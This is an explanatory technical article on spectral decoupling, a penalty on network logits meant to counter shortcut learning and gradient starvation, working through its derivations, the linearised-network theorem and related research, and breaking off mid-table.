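# Spectral decoupling: can a penalty on a network's outputs stop it relying on learned shortcuts?

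## What is a learned shortcut, and why does cross-entropy training pick it up?

Spectral decoupling is a method for training neural networks that sort inputs into classes. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* to remedy a common failure, in which a network relies on some incidental property of the inputs. Such a network scores well on its training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails wherever that property no longer goes with the right answer. The method adds a penalty on large raw outputs to the quantity that training minimises. The argument for this penalty is based on how ordinary training behaves once a network has found an easy rule.

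### Shortcuts and stable features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures of this kind to shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach because they rely heavily on the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate whether the patient had the disease.

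Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the positions changed. Shape and position fitted the training pictures equally well, so the pictures did not show which one the experimenters intended.

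A *shortcut feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data where the model will be used. A *stable feature* is one whose relation to the label stays the same across datasets. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on both the training data and the data the model will be used on. For example, position would be a good feature if stars and moons always appeared in the same corners as in training.

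Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book, an example from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020). A network studies chess positions in which a red arrow marks the best move. It can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Both rules fit the book perfectly, but only the first works in a book without arrows. The original example has two second-hand books, one with red arrows and one with handwritten solutions, and comparing them shows that the markings are incidental. Pezeshki and colleagues argue instead that one book should be enough, because the first already contains everything needed to learn chess. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because the network then fails to learn chess as well.

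Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, face the same problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the alignment problem as the gap between what people want from a system and the stand-in objective it learns from, and one of its examples is a cow detector that relies on the grass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

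### What one example contributes to training

Suppose the chess network takes a position and a candidate move and predicts whether the move is the best one. It outputs a single number f, the *logit*, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. A positive logit means yes, a negative one means no, and a larger absolute value means more confidence. The correct label y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The *margin* m = y·f is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence in the correct label.

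The probability that the network gives to the correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). *Cross-entropy*, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)).

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over the training examples and takes no measure against shortcuts. It does so by *gradient descent*: compute how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters, move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. By the chain rule of calculus, the push that one example gives to a parameter θ is the product of two factors:

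push on θ = 1/(1 + exp(m)) × (change in m per unit change in θ).

The first factor equals one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label, so it depends only on how well the network already does on that example and is the same for every parameter. The second factor depends on the parameter.

| Margin m | Probability of correct label | Loss | Training signal 1/(1 + exp(m)) |
|---|---|---|---|
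| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The same expression holds with more than two classes if we define the margin as the correct class's logit minus a smooth maximum of all the other logits. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the derivation.

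We can split the chess network's margin into a part that comes from the arrow and a part that comes from understanding the position, m = a + c. At the start both are about zero and the signal is 0.5. Arrows are easy to detect, so a grows quickly. By the time a reaches 5, with c still near zero, the signal has dropped to 0.007. The signal multiplies every update from this example, so parameters that might have learned some chess now get a push about 75 times weaker than at the start, even though the network has still learned almost no chess. In a book with no arrows, the margin would still be about zero and the signal about 0.5.

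The outcome here depends on learning speed. If the network learned chess as quickly as arrows, both parts of the margin would grow together. Parascandolo and colleagues observe more generally that training with gradient descent stops once the loss is low enough, so what the network has learned by then depends on how quickly different patterns emerge.

The argument is strongest when the arrow is always right. On a page where it points to a blunder, a network that relies on it has a negative margin, and the signal from that page is close to 1. Most real shortcuts have such exceptions, so some signal remains. The network may not learn the stable feature from it, since it can also lower the loss on a few exceptions by memorising them. Not everyone accepts that a fading signal is the main cause. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients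 and Cross Entropy*, observe that ordinary training picks up the shortcut even where the stable feature alone could bring the loss to zero. They attribute this to training's tendency to maximise margins.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. The term originally described how the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning others that are rarer but just as informative. The 2020 paper reworked the idea around how strong a feature is rather than how often it occurs.

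Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a small result that quantifies the effect. In their setup, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction q of them also contain a second feature. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify an example. Training stops once the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class. The logit for an input with only the rarer feature is then at most q times the logit for an input with only the common one. If q is 0.1 and the required confidence is 99.99%, an input with only the common feature has a logit of about 9.2, and one with only the rarer feature has a logit of at most 0.92, which is a probability of no more than 72%. If q is 0.01, the maximum probability for the rarer feature alone is 52%, barely better than chance.

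The second feature's rarity alone would slow its learning, but sharing examples with the common feature slows it further. On examples that contain both, the common feature's contribution is part of the exponent that scales the rarer feature's updates. The proof requires a network with one hidden layer, convenient starting weights and classes that are already well separated, an assumption described in the paper as very strong.

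They also ran a test on photographs, brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture before training a standard deep network on them. The network classified held-out pictures with the same alteration perfectly, but got only 43.2% of the untouched test pictures right. The researchers concluded that it used brightness exclusively and had not learned other features, such as whiskers and outlines. The first conclusion seems safe, but the second is harder to draw from one accuracy figure. Untouched photographs still vary in brightness, so a network that had learned something about whiskers but gave brightness far more weight could fail in much the same way. Whether a feature is missing or just outweighed by brightness matters a good deal for spectral decoupling.

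In a web summary of *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki attributes the effect to over-confidence, where a network becomes too sure of its predictions after capturing one or a few dominant features. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, known in psychology as blocking. An animal that has learned to associate a flash of light with food sometimes fails to associate a new, equally reliable cue with food.

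There are hints of the pattern outside ordinary classification too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to walk to an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then retrained them on a second object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they did without the overlap. Brown and Young consider this consistent with gradient starvation, but equally consistent with the known tendency of networks to become less adaptable as training goes on. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an analogous state in the safety training of reasoning models, where refusals become tied to prompt templates and sensitive keywords and the training signal then fades. This analogy is looser, because the signal in their reinforcement-learning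 runs fades when the rewards reach their maximum.

### When starvation helps

Starvation can be useful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that it may partly explain why deep networks generalise as well as they do, because a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly conjecture that leaving the weaker features unlearned protects the network from overfitting when the training and test data come from the same source. The dominant features then predict the label in both, as the red arrows would if every book had them.

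Relying on a dominant feature does harm when that feature stops working and the network has learned no other feature it can use instead. Whether this happens depends on where the model will be used, which cannot be determined from the training set. A method that makes networks learn more features is therefore unlikely to be an improvement everywhere.

### Confidence without limit

Cross-entropy loss falls as the margin grows, however large the margin already is, so there is no level at which the arrow's share of the margin would settle and let the rest of the network catch up. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) proves that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. For example, doubling a margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from about 0.007 to 0.00005 without changing the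 answer.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out the consequences for linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Data is *linearly separable* if some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. Pezeshki and colleagues note that this is usually the case when inputs have many dimensions. On separable data, no finite parameters minimise the loss. Gradient descent drives the loss towards zero while the parameters and the margin of every training example go to infinity.

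The margin grows only like the logarithm of training time, because at a large margin m the signal is roughly exp(−m), so each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Still, training can end up mainly increasing the network's confidence. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that had already reached perfect training accuracy, and traced the networks' very large logits partly to gradients that line up with a direction they call naïve loss minimisation.

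Barron and colleagues show that standard code rounds the signal on the correct class's logit to exactly zero once the margin passes about 16.6 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format. So in low precision, a confident example can go from contributing very little signal on that logit to contributing none.

The usual way to limit this growth is *weight decay*, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss and so pulls every parameter towards zero. When Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding error and trained networks on modular addition, margins kept rising without weight decay and levelled off with it, at about 18 for a common optimiser setting. But an example contributes almost nothing to training long before its margin reaches 18, and Pezeshki and colleagues derive gradient starvation from a loss that already includes weight decay.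 Weight decay restrains the logits only indirectly, through the parameters.

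## What does spectral decoupling add to the loss?

Spectral decoupling (SD) adds a cost for large logits, so that the loss on each training example is lowest at some finite margin. For one example with logit f and margin m, the loss becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)·m².

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is half the squared logit, multiplied by a *penalty weight* λ that sets how strongly training discourages large logits. Since m is f or −f, m² equals f². In *Gradient Starvation*, the second term replaces weight decay.

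In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the method takes one extra line:

```python
f = net(x).squeeze(-1)                     # one logit per example
loss = softplus(-y * f).mean()             # cross-entropy, y = +1 or -1
loss = loss + 0.5 * lam * (f ** 2).mean()  # the SD penalty
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

Here softplus(t) means log(1 + exp(t)). Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, give similar code that averages the squared logits over all the network's outputs. If the network has one output for each of two classes, the margin is the difference d between the two logits. The penalty for a given d is smallest when the logits are +d/2 and −d/2, which have an average square of d²/4. A λ of 0.01 in such a network therefore has the same effect as 0.0025 in the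 formula above, so values of λ from different papers are not always comparable.

### The preferred margin

The training signal from cross-entropy, 1/(1 + exp(m)), pushes the margin up, and the penalty pushes back with a force of λm. The two balance where

1/(1 + exp(m)) = λm.

The left side falls steadily from 0.5 at m = 0, and the right side rises steadily from zero, so the equation has exactly one solution, a positive value called the *preferred margin*.

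| Penalty weight λ | Preferred margin | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 8.7 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

With SD, the loss pushes low margins up more strongly than it pushes high margins down. When λ = 0.01, an example three units below the preferred margin gets an upward push of about 0.41, while an example three units above it gets a downward push of about 0.06.

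In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) study losses that add a convex penalty on the logit to cross-entropy. Their experiments use the squared logit. Each of these losses is lowest at a finite margin. A linear model usually cannot give every example exactly that margin, because all the examples share the same weights, so training gathers the margins around that value as tightly as the data allow.

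### How this differs from weight decay

Weight decay limits logits only through the parameters, and different features can need very different weights to produce the same logit. Suppose a linear model receives a red arrow in the chess book as an input of size 10, and a subtle pattern of pieces as an input of size 1. To contribute 3 to the logit, the arrow needs a weight of 0.3 and the pattern a weight of 3. Weight decay penalises the square of the weight, so the penalty is 100 times smaller for the arrow. SD penalises the logit directly, so the penalty for a logit of 3 is the same whichever feature produced it.

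Beck and colleagues point out that a logit penalty splits into a separate term for each example, while weight decay ties all the examples together through the overall size of the weights. Weight decay therefore doesn't give each example its own preferred margin.

Pohjonen and colleagues trained their prostate-cancer networks with SD and no weight decay, and compared them with networks that used a small amount of weight decay instead. Comparing SD with another penalty is a fairer test than comparing it with no penalty.

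### Two ways to lower the loss

*Gradient Starvation* gives an informal argument for why the penalty should help. Partway through training, the network can lower the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned from other examples or by learning a new feature. Greater confidence in the old feature also raises the logits of all the other examples that contain it, which reduces their cross-entropy slightly but greatly increases the SD penalty.

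Suppose ten pages have a clear red arrow and a margin of 5, and an eleventh has a faded arrow that moves the logit half as much, giving a margin of 2.5. With cross-entropy alone, a stronger response to arrows lowers the loss on all eleven pages. With λ = 0.01, the loss on a page is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, which the ten clear pages already exceed. Strengthening the response to arrows now raises the total loss on the clear pages at a rate of about 0.43 per unit added to each of their margins, while lowering the loss on the faded page by only 0.025. Gradient descent will therefore weaken the response to arrows. Responding to a chess pattern found only on the faded page would lower that page's loss at a rate of about 0.05 per unit of margin, without changing the loss on the other ten.

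This example works because the new pattern is missing from the pages on which the network is already confident. Real chess knowledge would apply to all eleven pages, and using it would push the ten clear ones further past the preferred margin, just as a stronger response to arrows would. The penalty depends only on the total margin, not on which feature supplied it. So the informal argument is good where the new feature is concentrated in examples with low margins, and much weaker where every example contains both features. The paper's formal proof, which is about an idealised network, uses a different argument.

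### What the plain penalty cannot change

Suppose a model is flexible enough to give any logit to any input, and has unlimited data. Consider an input whose label is +1 with probability p. Its average loss is

p·log(1 + exp(−f)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + exp(f)) + (λ/2)·f².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best logit:

p − σ(f) = λf,

where the *logistic function* σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)) is the model's probability for the label +1. Without a penalty, σ(f) = p and the model reports the true probability. With one, we can rewrite the condition as σ(f) + λf = p. The left side increases with f and equals 1/2 when f is zero, so f is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. This holds for every λ. The penalty makes the ideal model less confident, but does not change a single one of its decisions. It doesn't even change the order in which the model ranks inputs, since a higher p still means a higher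 f.

For example, suppose the arrow is right on 90% of pages and a reading of the position is right on 80%, with independent errors and equally many good and bad moves. When the arrow indicates yes and the reading indicates no, the probability of yes is about 0.69. The ideal logit is 0.81 without a penalty, 0.56 with λ = 0.1 and 0.15 with λ = 1. All three are positive, so the ideal model follows the arrow every time.

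This is an instance of a general theorem. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) prove in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that a convex loss on the margin leads to the ideal decision exactly when it is differentiable at zero margin and slopes downwards there. The squared penalty is flat at zero, so the SD loss has a slope of −1/2 there for every λ.

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a classifier: too little data, too limited a model, and the use of a convenient loss instead of the error rate. Their theorem concerns only the third. If SD changes a decision, the cause must be limited data, a limited model, or a training run that doesn't end at the minimum.

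All of these matter in practice, and they can raise the error rate more when the penalty is heavy. The bound in the same paper, applied to SD, implies that a model's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most √((2 + 8λ) × excess loss). If the average loss is 0.005 above the minimum, the error rate can be at most 10 percentage points too high with λ = 0, but up to about 22 points with λ = 1. *Gradient Starvation* reports that raising λ too far hurt accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, whereas an ideal model would have lost no accuracy.

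Beck and colleagues give an example in which the penalty helps when data are limited. Each input has one coordinate that always reveals the label and many that are random noise. With fewer than two examples per coordinate, a linear model can use the noise to separate the training data, and ordinary training overfits. With any positive penalty weight, one example per coordinate is enough for perfect test accuracy. Once there are more examples than coordinates, the only weights that put every example at exactly the preferred margin are those that use the informative coordinate alone.

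Training time also matters in this example. With a small penalty weight, the model first overfits and only later finds the right solution. This delay grows without limit as the weight approaches zero, so stopping training early would make the penalty appear to have no effect.

The result about ideal decisions is also limited to inputs that can occur in the training data. If the arrow is correct on every page, no training page shows the arrow and the position in conflict, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model does on such a page. The model's behaviour there depends on the architecture and on how training went. In principle, SD therefore has more freedom to change the outcome when a shortcut is perfect than when it has many exceptions.

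### Separate targets for the two classes

For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, *Gradient Starvation* uses a different penalty, which pulls the logit towards a constant target γ:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)·(f − γ)².

Each class has its own λ and γ, so there are four numbers to tune instead of the plain form's one. The paper treats the classes separately because one has more than five times as many examples as the other. It adds that this form also provably decouples the learning of features and seemed to work better on this task.

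Unlike the plain penalty, this one can change the ideal decision. Write λ₊ and γ₊ for the positive class, and λ₋ and γ₋ for the negative class. If we repeat the derivation above and ask which p makes the best logit zero, we get the new decision threshold:

p* = (1/2 − λ₋γ₋) / (1 + λ₊γ₊ − λ₋γ₋).

If both penalty weights are 0.1 and the targets are 3 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, the threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.38, so an input with a 40% chance of being positive is classified as positive. The threshold stays at 0.50 if both targets are zero, even when the penalty weights differ. It also stays at 0.50 if the weights are equal and the targets differ only in sign, such as +3 and −3.

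The tuned CelebA values were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for one class, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the other. If we take the formula as written, with γ as the target for a single raw logit, and treat the second class as positive, these values shift the threshold slightly, to 0.47. Pohjonen and colleagues used the same form in a prostate-cancer experiment with an artificial shortcut, and their tuned values give a threshold of 0.39 under the same assumptions. There would be no shift in a network with two outputs that share one target, because the target would move both logits together.

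Users sometimes need a lower threshold. A threshold of 0.38, for example, is right if missing a positive case is about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, Scott (2010) extends the theory of Bartlett and colleagues to cases where mistakes on one class are worse than mistakes on the other, and covers losses that treat the two classes differently.

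But a lower threshold also makes it harder to tell whether the network relies less on shortcuts. If the worst-performing group belongs to the positive class, its accuracy can rise just because the model predicts "positive" more often, with no change in the features it uses. Moving an ordinary network's threshold could have the same effect, so a fair test should compare the four-number form with an ordinary network whose threshold can also be adjusted.

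### Other ways to limit confidence

SD belongs to a large family of methods, and its formula was not entirely new. The same squared penalty on logits is also called logit squeezing when used as a defence against images altered to fool a network.

*Label smoothing* is the best-known similar method. It trains the network to give the correct label a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, which makes the preferred margin log((1 − ε)/ε). An ε of 0.033 gives a preferred margin of about 3.4, the same as SD with λ = 0.01. Beck and colleagues show that label smoothing is equivalent to cross-entropy plus a particular convex penalty on the logits. It differs from SD mainly on very confident examples. Far above the preferred margin, the downward push from label smoothing levels off at ε, here 0.033, while the push from SD keeps growing and is about 0.1 at a margin of 10.

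A *confidence penalty* rewards the network for the entropy of its output, which measures how uncertain its prediction is. With a weight of 0.3, this penalty too has a preferred margin of about 3.4. But its pull weakens at high margins, where the entropy is nearly flat. At a margin of 10, the downward push is only about 0.0001, so if the network has become very confident about an example, it will probably stay that way.

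*Squared-error training* replaces cross-entropy with (1 − m)², which sets a target margin of 1 for every example. *Gradient Starvation* objects that a good target is hard to choose, since some cats look more like cats than others. It also conjectures that squared-error training avoids gradient starvation, which could explain results where it produced more robust models. When λ is large, the SD loss is close to a squared error with a target of about 2/(1 + 4λ). When λ is small, it is more forgiving, since a typical cat can have a margin well above the preferred one with little added loss while the network works on the odd-looking cats.

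It's not clear how much the exact shape of the penalty matters. Beck and colleagues argue that the accuracy of linear classifiers depends little on the choice or weight of the convex penalty, as long as there is one. If that carries over to deep networks that learn their own features, label smoothing should reduce reliance on shortcuts about as well as SD does. *Gradient Starvation* compares SD with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling its internal signals) on a toy problem, and finds that none of the three has the same effect. Comparing SD with label smoothing tuned to the same preferred margin would be a harder test for SD.

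## How could one learned feature stop another from being learned?

In the informal account of gradient starvation, a feature that the network learns early uses up the training signal that would have taught it another. Turning this into a theorem requires a precise definition of "feature", a measure of how far a network has learned one, and a model of training simple enough to solve. *Gradient Starvation* gets these by studying two-class problems and treating the network as linear in its parameters.

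### Treating the network as linear

Take a network with parameters θ and a set of training examples. For each example, we can compute how much the logit would change per unit change in each parameter. Stacking the results gives a matrix Φ with one row per example and one column per parameter. In a very wide network Φ hardly changes during training, because so many parameters share the work that each one moves only slightly. Treating Φ as constant gives

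ŷ = Φθ,

where ŷ lists the logits on the training examples, and both ŷ and θ count from their starting values. Researchers call this the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) description of a network.

This makes the mathematics manageable but removes much of what people usually mean by feature learning. During training, a linearised network cannot build a new detector for digit shapes and can only change how much it uses each direction already in Φ at the start. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that the description is accurate only for very wide networks, and all its experiments train ordinary networks, in which Φ changes.

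### Features, strengths and responses

Let Y be the diagonal matrix of labels, +1 or −1. The margins of all the examples are then YΦθ. A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix YΦ into independent parts:

YΦ = USVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space, called *NTK features*. The diagonal matrix S holds the *feature strengths* s₁, s₂, …. Moving the parameters one unit along feature j changes the margins by a total amount s_j, and the entries of U give the distribution of that change over the examples. Feature j pushes example i towards its correct label if u_ij is positive and towards the wrong label if it is negative. A feature whose entries in U are all positive agrees perfectly with the labels.

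The network's *response* to the features is

z = UᵀYŷ = SVᵀθ,

so z_j measures how much the network has come to use feature j. Going the other way, the margin of example i is a weighted sum of the responses:

m_i = u_i1·z₁ + u_i2·z₂ + …

Splitting the chess network's margin into an arrow part and a chess part was an informal version of this sum.

An NTK feature is a mathematical direction that need not match anything a person would call colour or shape, though sometimes it roughly does. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, examined a version of coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits tinted red or green, in which the colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variance in the images, and digit class for 16.6%. The two directions of greatest variance mostly separated the colours, both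 in the raw images and in the network's gradients before training, so the strongest NTK features were probably close to colour.

### Where the features interact

The theory starts from cross-entropy with weight decay:

Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖².

In this formula, λ is the coefficient of weight decay, not of a logit penalty. To produce a response z_j, the parameters have to move a distance z_j/s_j along feature j, which adds λz_j²/(2s_j²) to the weight-decay penalty. The same response therefore adds less penalty when the feature is strong, like the large red arrow in the earlier example, than when it is weak, like the subtle pattern of pieces.

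The weight-decay penalty splits into one term per feature. Cross-entropy doesn't, because it is a curved function of each example's total margin. Once feature 1 has raised an example's margin, raising it further with feature 2 reduces the loss by less.

With squared error, the sum of (1 − m_i)² over all examples also splits into one term per feature, because the columns of U are perpendicular. Each response then has its own best value, whatever the strengths of the other features. *Gradient Starvation* notes that most earlier theory of linearised networks used squared error, for which features develop independently. The interaction appears with the loss normally used for classification.

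### One variable per training example

The cross-entropy optimum has no simple formula in terms of θ. The paper therefore moves to an equivalent problem, the *dual*, with one variable α per training example. It relies on the identity

log(1 + exp(−m)) = the maximum over α of [H(α) − αm],

where α lies between 0 and 1 and H(α) = −α·log α − (1 − α)·log(1 − α). The maximum occurs at α = 1/(1 + exp(m)). This is the training signal from the first section, so at the optimum α_i is the signal that example i still provides.

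For fixed α, the loss is quadratic in θ, and the best parameters are θ = (1/λ)·ΦᵀYα. In other words, the solution is a sum of the examples' gradients, each weighted by its remaining signal. Substituting this back leaves a problem in α alone:

maximise Σ H(α_i) − (1/2λ)·αᵀUS²Uᵀα.

If α follows the gradient of this expression uphill with learning rate η, then

dα_i/dt = η·[log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − (1/λ)·Σ_k (US²Uᵀ)_ik·α_k].

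The entry in row i and column k of the matrix US²Uᵀ measures how much a training update from example k raises the margin of example i. If that entry is positive, learning from example k leaves less training signal from example i.

The coupling disappears in two special cases. If all the features have equal strength, US²Uᵀ is s² times the identity matrix. If each feature belongs to a single example, US²Uᵀ is also diagonal, and the response to a feature depends only on that feature's own strength. This dependence is weak, since raising s² from 100λ to 10,000λ raises the response only from about 3.4 to 7.2.

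The paper acknowledges that α does not follow the same path in this equation as it does in real training. Only the end points are guaranteed to match. The theory therefore describes which features a fully trained network uses, whereas the informal explanation is about which features it learns first.

### The definition and the theorem

*Gradient Starvation* gives the following definition. Let z_j* be the network's response to feature j at the training optimum. Feature i *starves* feature j if

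dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0.

Feature j counts as starved if making feature i stronger would lower the network's final response to j, even slightly. The response doesn't have to be near zero.

The paper's Theorem 2 proves that starvation occurs in a minimal case, with two features and two examples. Feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, and the matrix U has the following entries, where δ is a small positive number:

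| | Feature 1 (stronger) | Feature 2 (weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

Each feature belongs almost entirely to one example. The theorem states that, for a linearised network trained with weight-decayed cross-entropy, dz₂*/d(s₁²) is negative.

The proof uses two approximations. It replaces log(1 − α) with −α, which is accurate when the remaining signals are small, and it keeps only terms proportional to δ. The final expression in the paper is long, but it simplifies to

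dz₂*/d(s₁²) ≈ −δ · (s₂²/λ²) · α₁(α₂ − α₁) / [(1 + log(1/α₁))·(1 + log(1/α₂))],

where α₁ and α₂ are the signals that would remain on the two examples without any coupling. The stronger feature leaves less signal on its own example, so α₁ is smaller than α₂ and everything after −δ is positive. The sign stays the same if we repeat the calculation without the first approximation.

Strengthening feature 1 has two opposite effects on the learning of feature 2. It raises the margin of example 2 through the weight δ, which leaves less signal there for learning feature 2. It also raises the margin of example 1, where feature 2 is slightly harmful, so example 1 hinders the learning of feature 2 less than before. The first effect is larger whenever feature 1 is already stronger than feature 2, which is why the theorem requires unequal strengths.

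By the same algebra, when δ is positive, strengthening the weaker feature also lowers the response to the stronger one. Each feature starves the other under the formal definition, so the definition describes competition between features, which is not obvious from the name "starvation". Dominance by one feature is a special case.

The theorem assumes that U is close to the identity matrix, which is restrictive. Each column of U has length 1, so a shortcut that 10,000 examples share equally has a weight of only 0.01 on each. Even a simple linear task fails the assumption if every example contains the shortcut. *Gradient Starvation* suggests reading the two examples as two blocks and says that the reasoning extends naturally to more features, but the theorem covers only the two-dimensional case.

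The proof also requires that the features' strengths not be too unequal, because it drops a term of size δ²s₁², which must be small compared with s₂². If feature 1 is ten times as strong as feature 2 and δ is 0.1, the two terms are equal. The expansion is therefore least reliable for very unequal features, where starvation should do the most damage according to the paper. Starvation could still occur there. The paper also solves a two-example case with strong coupling numerically, and the response to the weaker feature falls in that case too.

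### Why the sign of δ matters

δ is the weight of the strong feature on the example that mainly relies on the weak one. A positive δ means that the strong feature helps there as well. In the chess book, it would be a page where the arrow points, perhaps faintly, to the best move, so the network can do without some of its chess knowledge.

A negative δ corresponds to a page where the arrow points to a blunder. Relying on arrows raises the training signal from that page, so the push towards learning chess grows with the strength of the arrow. In the formula above, the derivative is proportional to −δ, so it is positive when δ is negative, and a strong feature increases the final response to the weak one.

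Most real shortcuts are right on some examples and wrong on others, so both effects occur. The net effect depends on how common the exceptions are and how strongly they affect training, which a theorem about two examples can't determine.

### The two-moon demonstration

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the effect with a two-dimensional classification task. The training points form two crescents, one for each class, and both the horizontal and vertical coordinates carry information about the class. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary between them. When the researchers shift the points slightly, so that a straight line can separate the classes with a gap of 0.1, the network learns to separate them using only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss is almost zero and its predictions are very confident, but the boundary runs close to the data.

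Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary and gave it a much wider margin. Training longer did not restore it, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different architecture, different coordinates, or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The plotted boundaries are averages over ten runs with fresh data and starting weights, so the result is not due to one lucky run.

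The researchers also tracked the network's responses to two NTK features. Making the classes separable raised the first response and lowered the second, while SD held the first down and let the second grow. This fits the theory but doesn't test Theorem 2 directly, because shifting the points changes the entire matrix YΦ, whereas the theorem varies only the strength of one feature.

Adam's failure may not carry over to other data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on two-layer networks that classify clusters of points. Gradient descent gives a straight boundary with a poor margin, while Adam gives a curved one closer to the best possible classifier. The paper also reports that Adam did better on several datasets with shortcuts. So the choice of optimiser can affect which features a network learns, even if it made no difference on the two moons dataset.

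### Does it happen outside the linearised setting?

Ordinary networks change their features during training, so a result about fixed features might not apply to them. Researchers have since looked for the same competition without linearising the network.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built artificial datasets in which they could set the difficulty of both the stable feature and the shortcut. In one version, each feature was the product of several inputs, each +1 or −1, and using more inputs made the feature harder to learn. They measured how long a two-layer network took to learn the stable feature. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as hard as the stable feature caused some delay. Training time changed little as the shortcut agreed with the label more often, up to a threshold, and then rose sharply.

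*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem about a similar task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR. Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that usually equals the label, and the rest are noise. The network has two layers and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on fresh random batches, without weight decay.

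Without the shortcut, such a network can learn XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. According to the theorem, if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the same amount of training leaves the network relying entirely on the shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to 0% on examples where it is wrong.

In the proof, both features grow exponentially at similar rates early in training, but the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of about √d, which is ten when d is 100. At this stage the shortcut doesn't slow the learning of XOR. Once the shortcut has produced a large margin γ on the typical examples, however, the updates that would teach XOR shrink by a factor of about exp(−γ). The signal fades as in the informal story, but here the network can change its features.

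The exceptions keep a large signal, but in the theorem they are too rare to matter because their share of the data must shrink faster than 1/log d. If their share is instead fixed at r, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − r)/r), because the exceptions then pull it down as hard as the other examples pull it up. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, for a single idealised neuron, XOR then keeps growing and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The table applies their formulas with a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial XOR weight of 0.01, counting from when the shortcut stops growing.

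| Share of exceptions | Margin where the shortcut stops growing | Growth rate of XOR | Steps until XOR overtakes |
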